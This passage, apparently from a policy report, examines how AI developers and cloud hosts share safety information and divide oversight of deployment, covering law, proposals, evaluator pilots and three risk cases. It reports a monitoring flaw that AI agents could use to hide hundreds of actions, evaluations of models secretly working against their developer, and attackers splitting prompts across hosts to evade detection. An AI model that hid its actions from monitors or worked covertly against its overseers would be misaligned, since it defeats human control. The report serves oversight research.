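| EU Article 53(1)(a) | Model provider | AI Office and national authorities | None |
| EU Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider | Companies that build AI systems on the model | None, unless it builds a system |
| EU Article 25(4) | Suppliers | Provider of a high-risk system | Discloser |
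| California SB 53 | Developer | The public and the state | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | The public and the state | None |
| California AB 853 | Developer, through labels on content | People who see the content | Repositories must not knowingly offer systems without labels |
| Federal framework | Developer that volunteers | Federal agencies | None in the executive order |

### Legal limits on sharing

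Developers and hosts can agree to share more than the law requires, but other laws limit what they may exchange. Competition law matters most when the host sells its own models. In both the EU and the United States, competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive commercial information, especially about prices and future products. Anthropic can probably tell Google how often Claude's safeguards fail without much legal risk, but including launch dates and planned prices would increase that risk.

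Companies often deal with this by giving the information to a "clean team", whose members don't work on the competing product. A host could let its security staff read the test results but withhold them from the people who develop or price its own models.

Hosts also have to be careful about acting together. If three cloud companies agreed not to sell a model until it passed a certain test, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Each would face less legal risk if it refused the model on its own. A shared scale, such as the one for jailbreaks, also carries less risk, as long as each host decides for itself how to respond to a high score.

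Trade secrets are a weaker reason not to share information. A company can usually share a secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection, so trade secret law affects how a developer should share its results more than whether it can. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets when an original provider helps a new one, but it doesn't mention the written agreements with suppliers in Article 25(4). Schnurr points out that the Act's introductory text extends the protection to those suppliers.

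European data protection law mainly restricts what the host can send the developer. A host usually processes prompts on behalf of its customers and under their instructions. A developer that wants those prompts to improve its classifiers is using them for its own purpose, so it needs its own legal basis. The host can avoid much of this difficulty by sending only counts and examples that contain no customer data.

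Whether export controls apply may depend on who reads the information. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, and the Fable 5 directive covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Under similar controls, a host might be able to show a detailed attack to an engineer in Seattle but not to a colleague in Dublin. Published material generally falls outside these controls, so the controls are a much better reason to withhold a working exploit than to withhold a summary of test results.

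### Proposals to close the gap

Schnurr proposes that information should pass between companies in the supply chain that have contracts with each other. In the earlier example, the Madrid company would ask the Frankfurt host for what it needs, and the host would ask the Toronto developer. The host would then receive information as well as disclose it. Otherwise, the Madrid company would have to deal with every supplier directly, which may be impossible if it doesn't know who they are.

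One objection is that the strict rules for high-risk systems could end up applying to everyone. Any customer could decide to build a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, so a developer might have to prepare extra documents for every host. Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also forbid high-risk uses in their terms, but this wouldn't protect a supplier that knowingly accepted such a use.

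These limits would make the rule cheaper to follow but leave gaps. The Toronto developer has no direct contract with the Madrid company, so the host would depend on the terms it could negotiate. Schnurr recommends further guidance on this part of the chain. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which has an interest in how the rules treat hosts. He alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

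A bigger limitation is that "high-risk" refers to a system's intended use. A recruitment company needs to know whether the model ranks applicants accurately, but it has little reason to ask whether the model can help somebody design a pathogen. That information might therefore never pass through the host. A rule for hosts would have to cover dangerous capabilities regardless of what the customer plans to build.

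The AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. Standard terms would help a small host that can't afford to negotiate with a large developer. Schnurr warns that terms that are too rigid could quickly become outdated. A developer with a popular model could also refuse them. The terms would be more useful if the AI Office wrote a version for developers and hosts, with a deadline for reporting jailbreaks and a list of test results to share.

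Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give very sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for it. It would also be of limited use to a host such as AWS unless the recipient passed on practical instructions, such as how to adjust a filter to address a flaw.

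In the United States, a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Larger companies therefore know what officials expect, while smaller competitors have to guess.

A commentary in Semafor defends some of the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. This is a good reason to keep detailed results secret but a much weaker one to hide the procedure. Officials could publish the rules on who takes part and who learns the outcome without revealing what any model can do.

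A more direct solution would be to require developers to give hosts their safety results before each release, but there are serious objections to that timing. Companies are usually in a hurry to launch, so staff may rush any document that could delay them. Release is also late for some risks, because employees may already have used the model for months and a thief could already have stolen it. The requirement also would not cover models that the company never releases.

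Critics of release deadlines would prefer reports every quarter, or within about a month of a launch. Either schedule gives staff time to write carefully and makes it easier to include internal models. It works best when models change slowly enough that one model's results are a reasonable guide to the next model's. That condition may not hold when successors arrive as quickly as Fable 5.1 did.

The argument is convincing for long public reports but less convincing for reports to hosts, which have to decide before launch whether to sell the model. The law could require a short file before launch, limited to what the host needs to run the model safely. A careful developer would already have this information. The full report could follow each quarter, and either company would immediately tell the other about serious flaws.

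Even a short file would cost small developers proportionately more, and a duty to disclose results can discourage companies from running tests. Legislators could limit the requirement to models above a computing threshold, as they did in SB 53, and specify a few tests that all developers of such models must run.

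## Who should oversee deployment when information is divided

European and American law mostly leaves developers and hosts to settle between themselves who examines a model before launch and who may stop the launch. They have five main options. The developer can decide while the host relies on its judgement, the host can admit only the models that satisfy it, or the two companies can review each model together. The other two options are for both companies to give their information to an independent evaluator or to a public authority.

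### What each arrangement requires

| Arrangement | Information that must move | Who can stop a release | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Instructions on safeguards to the host, reports of flaws back | The developer | Little beyond the tests it runs anyway | The developer underrates or hides a risk, and nobody else can check |
| Host as gatekeeper | Test results and the exact version to the host | Each host, on its own service | Every host repeats much the same work | The developer takes a refused model to a less careful host |
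| Joint review | Test results to the host, its findings and usage data to the developer | Either company, if both must approve | Staff time, delay and exposure of secrets to a possible competitor | One company goes ahead anyway, as Microsoft did in India |
| Independent evaluator | Both companies' records to the evaluator | Nobody, unless a contract or law gives its findings that effect | Fees, office access and a risk of leaks | The companies limit what it examines or publishes |
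| Public authority | Both companies' records to the authority | The authority, on every service within its jurisdiction | Public money, delay and customers' privacy | It acts too late or on poor evidence |

A developer that decides alone can act quickly, because the people who find a danger don't have to persuade another company before stopping the launch. But the developer has to trust the host to maintain the safeguards it assumed when it made the decision.

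A gatekeeper provides a second opinion, but one host's refusal may achieve little if another accepts the model. Suppose four cloud companies each have an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and refusing it. If they judge independently, there is a 59% chance that at least one accepts the model, and customers can then use it there.

Joint review is simplest with one developer and one host. Anthropic sells Claude through AWS, Google and Microsoft, so it would need either three separate reviews or one shared review. Separate reviews might reach different decisions, while a shared review would have three competitors discussing Anthropic's unreleased model. An independent evaluator could examine the model once for all three hosts.

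A public authority can have the power to stop a launch everywhere, but its reviews take time. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, and a review that used all 30 days of early access under the federal framework would have taken more than a third of that time.

### Could a host do some of a regulator's work?

Developers often rent the machines on which they train and run their models, so cloud companies can see some of what developers do. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Companies that rent out computing power, which the paper calls compute providers, would have four roles:

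- As securers, they protect models, algorithms and data from theft.
- As record-keepers, they keep general information about who uses how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their use of the machines matches what they have declared.
- As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

Suppose a developer must notify the government before a very large training run. The compute provider could demand proof of the notice before making the machines available. It could then compare the computing power the developer used with the amount the developer had declared.

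The proposal covers companies that rent out machines for customers to use largely as they like. It excludes services that offer ready-made models, as managed hosts do. Heim and colleagues say only that the four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate such services. In the proposal, the cloud company also supervises a developer that is its customer, whereas a managed host's customers are the people who use the model, and the developer is its supplier.

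The table sets the paper's view of what is feasible for compute providers beside what each role would mean for a host.

| Role | Compute provider, according to Heim and colleagues | Managed host | Open-weight repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against determined experts | Carries over, because the host holds a copy of the weights | Hardly applies, because the repository gives the weights away |
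| Record-keeper | Highly feasible | Carries over, but the useful records include prompts | Can record downloads, but not use |
| Verifier | Can probably check identity and the size of a job, but not the customer's code or data without looking at them | Carries over in part | Can check the uploaded files, but not what people do with them |
| Enforcer | Can cut off an account, but cannot yet single out a model | Carries over and becomes stronger | Can remove the file, but not the copies |

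A managed host is a stronger enforcer than a compute provider because it installed the model and knows which machines run it. It can switch off one model without interrupting the rest of a customer's service. A compute provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data to find out which model was running.

Record-keeping by a host intrudes on customers' privacy much more than the record-keeping Heim and colleagues propose. Their proposal relies mainly on figures that providers already collect for billing, and it focuses on the few companies with very large workloads. A host needs prompts to recognise misuse, including those of small customers, because the number of tokens a customer bought doesn't show whether the customer asked about pathogens.

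As a verifier, the host can compare the files it received with the developer's record of the tested version and repeat some of the tests. It can identify the account holder, but often not the end users. It can't confirm how the developer trained the model unless the training ran on the host's machines.

Two details of the proposal would be useful for hosts. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to standardize their reporting so that a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting its work among several providers. An attacker can split prompts among hosts in the same way. Heim and colleagues also want to keep verification separate from enforcement, partly because a violation may call for something other than cutting off access. This separation would also help when a host competes with the developer, because the host could report a suspected violation without choosing the penalty.

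### Developers or deployers?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, asks whether the developer of the most capable models or the deployer should have the last word when AI systems take important actions inside organisations. The deployer is the organisation that authorises the action and bears the consequences, such as a bank whose AI agent sends documents to an outside law firm. The term therefore usually describes a host's customer rather than the host.

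The argument for having developers oversee deployment is that they see dangerous abilities first. They know how they tested the model and what they learned about catastrophic risks, and they can hold the model back before those abilities spread. Customers may be unable to detect the same dangers in time.

Wang's main reply is that this would give developers authority without making them bear the consequences. The developer may know that the model is generally cautious, but not whether the bank has approved this law firm or whether the agent is about to send the file from an employee's personal account. Wang also points out that developers have become more secretive, which makes it harder to justify giving them more power. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

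Deployers know these local facts and must answer to regulators and customers when something goes wrong. An instruction to change a configuration may look routine to the developer even though it could stop a company's payments. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

The strongest objection to oversight by deployers is that they vary greatly in skill and can't see a model's hidden abilities. A bank could check every action its agent takes and never learn that the model can help somebody design a pathogen. Wang accepts this and would let developers decide whether to release a model or give it dangerous tools, while deployers decide whether a particular action goes ahead. If an action raises both kinds of risk, the developer and the deployer would both have to approve it.

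This is a sensible division, but the comparison behind it favours deployers more than it should. Wang rates both sides on six criteria and puts developers ahead on only one, seeing new dangers early. Two of the other criteria are whether control works across different companies' software and whether it leaves a usable record. Wang designed an earlier scheme for approving AI actions to do both, and acknowledges a risk of bias in favour of such schemes. The criteria are also unweighted, although early warning might matter more than the other five together for a model that could help to make a biological weapon.

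Hosts have no obvious place in Wang's division. AWS knows less than Anthropic about what Claude can do, and less than the bank about whether to send a file outside. But it knows how accounts behave and whether the safeguards work on its machines. That is a good reason to let a host suspend an account or keep a model off its own service, but not a strong reason to let it decide whether anyone should release the model or whether the bank may send its file.

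### When two companies' rules apply to one request

As Ansari describes, a prompt sent to Claude on Google Cloud has to satisfy both Anthropic's rules and Google's. Google runs its own classifier for child sexual abuse material on images sent to Claude, in addition to Anthropic's filters. For designated models, including Fable, Google also logs prompts and answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own practice. A customer who had read only about Anthropic's 30-day requirement might underestimate how long Google keeps the data.

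Either company's filter can block a request, so combining refusals is simple. The host's filter, which the developer can't turn off, can still catch something when the developer's filter fails. But the same model may refuse different things on different clouds, and a customer may not know which company to ask for a correction. Unless the companies' contract requires it, neither has to check how their rules work together.

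Ansari also rated which of the twenty ways of overseeing models in use could serve as a main instrument for each type of overseer. Ten could do so for cloud platforms, seven for a national government, five for a group of governments, and one for an industry that regulates itself. This supports giving hosts a large part in oversight, but the platforms' instruments don't cover downloaded weights.

They also depend on an honest host. Commercial services already contain the technical basis for 15 of the 20 measures, but Ansari found that far fewer would be adequate if the host itself were the adversary. (Ansari calls the company that runs the model the "deployer", so here the word does mean the host.)

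| Resources of the adversary | Adequate measures if the adversary is a user | Adequate measures if the adversary is the host |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The host operates the meters, filters and logs, so it can switch them off or falsify what they record. Only two measures remain adequate against a host with medium resources, and both rely on cryptography. One is attestation, in which protected hardware produces a signed statement of which model and software it is running. Anthropic could use this to confirm that Bedrock runs the tested version and the current classifiers, without reading any prompts. Suitable hardware exists, but none of the four services Ansari studied offers attestation to customers who send requests to a hosted model. Ansari estimates that adding it would take roughly two to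 three years.

The counts in the table are one author's judgements, and no second person checked them. AWS and Google are also unlikely to act like hostile states. A careless or hurried host is a more realistic concern, and Microsoft needed no unusual resources to test GPT-4 in India without approval. A contract could reduce some of this risk by letting the developer inspect the host's safeguards without notice.

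### Outside evaluators in 2026

The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found several vulnerabilities in its internal monitoring, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

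In September, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic then gave a six-person team from METR access comparable to an employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

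Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such significant commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture may still do good work, but it has more to lose from a critical report than an evaluator with no other business with Anthropic.

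OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that the first assessments focus on models in training and internal use:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error.
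- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they give evaluators much less than the employee-level access Altman promised, and that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027. Its scope would include how test results inform release decisions, which makes it the closest of these projects to overseeing deployment.

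Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

None of these projects is known to cover a host's records. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's evaluators may examine how the company deploys its models, which could include its dealings with AWS. But Anthropic's employees can't read Bedrock's logs, so an evaluator with the same access can't either. The evaluator would need a separate agreement with AWS, and AWS might need its customers' permission.

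The White House accord of September 2026 does not clearly fill this gap. Under this voluntary agreement, companies are to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest hosting services, are not listed. Google is, but reports on the accord describe oversight of AI developers and don't mention the models Google hosts for other companies. CNBC adds that it is still unsettled how evaluators will be funded, how much access they will have and whom they will report to.

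Another difficulty is that assessments can take too long. Apollo's took four months, which is longer than the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An assessment like that can show whether a developer's methods are sound, but a host that needs an answer before a launch next month would require a much shorter check.

### Three cases

Suppose a developer finds in unpublished tests that its new model can help design a pathogen, and the host doesn't know about the tests. Or suppose the host finds a prompt that gets past a classifier, and the developer doesn't know. In the third case, described earlier, an attacker sends 60 variations of a prompt through each of four services, so that none of them investigates.

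| Arrangement | Dangerous ability known only to the developer | Safeguard flaw found only by the host | Misuse spread over several hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Works if the developer acts on its own results | The developer can repair the flaw everywhere, but only if the host reports it | The developer sees only its own service |
| Host as gatekeeper | Fails unless the host's own tests reveal the ability | The host can add a filter at once, but only on its own service | Each host sees 60 attempts |
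| Joint review | Works if the developer shares the results | Best: the host supplies the prompts and the developer repairs the classifier | One developer and one host see at most 120 attempts |
| Independent evaluator | Best: it can look for results that the developer did not volunteer | Can settle a dispute about severity, but more slowly | Works only if every service agrees to take part |
| Public authority | Can stop the release everywhere, if it learns of the ability | Can withdraw the model everywhere, perhaps for a minor flaw | Best: it can require every service to report |

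An evaluator inside the developer is best placed to discover a dangerous ability because it can compare the tests the developer ran with those it reported. A host such as AWS could refuse to launch a model until the evaluator confirmed that the developer's safety file was complete and contained no result that should stop the release. This would give the evaluator's findings some force without a new law, and the evaluator wouldn't have to give the host the unpublished results. The evaluator needs access to the model as well as to the records, because it would have to run any relevant test the developer had not.

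The two companies already have everything they need to repair the flaw. If they have agreed in advance on a severity scale and a deadline, they can start the same day. Anthropic and AWS worked together on Fable 5's protections in June, but only after the government had restricted the model. An outsider is still useful when the companies disagree about how dangerous the flaw is.

Banks have faced a problem similar to the spread-out attack for decades. A criminal can divide a large sum among several banks so that no single transfer looks suspicious. Ansari considers the international rules against money laundering the closest existing model for monitoring AI use. Under these rules, banks identify their customers and report suspicious activity, and national financial intelligence units exchange information across borders.

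For AI, the main difficulty is matching the prompts without collecting everybody's conversations. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if one letter changes, so it wouldn't link the attacker's variations. A fingerprint that measures similarity would link them, but it would also reveal something about what each customer wrote. The services could limit this by reporting only groups of similar prompts that a classifier had flagged. If each of the four services flagged 40 of the attacker's 60 attempts and reported any group larger than 20, the authority would receive four groups and could connect 160 attempts. It could then ask the services to look at the accounts, including the prompts that the classifiers had missed.

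Hosts might look less carefully for problems if every report could lead to a lawsuit. Aviation separates incident reporting from liability, and Ansari recommends the same for AI. The protection should cover the report and not the host's conduct, or a careless host could escape responsibility by reporting its own failures.

A public authority comes closest to handling all three cases, since a law could require both companies to tell it everything. But it would then hold unpublished test results, working jailbreaks and customers' prompts from the whole industry, making it an extremely attractive target for thieves. It would also have to judge a new flaw within days, probably with fewer people who understood the model than the companies had. Unless it placed its own staff inside the developers, it could still miss results they chose not to report.

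Under the other arrangements, an evaluator can't compel a host to take part, and a developer working with one host can't see what happens on other services. The cases also need responses at different times. The developer's dangerous result matters most before launch, the host's finding needs a response within days, and someone has to watch for misuse spread across services for as long as the model is on sale.
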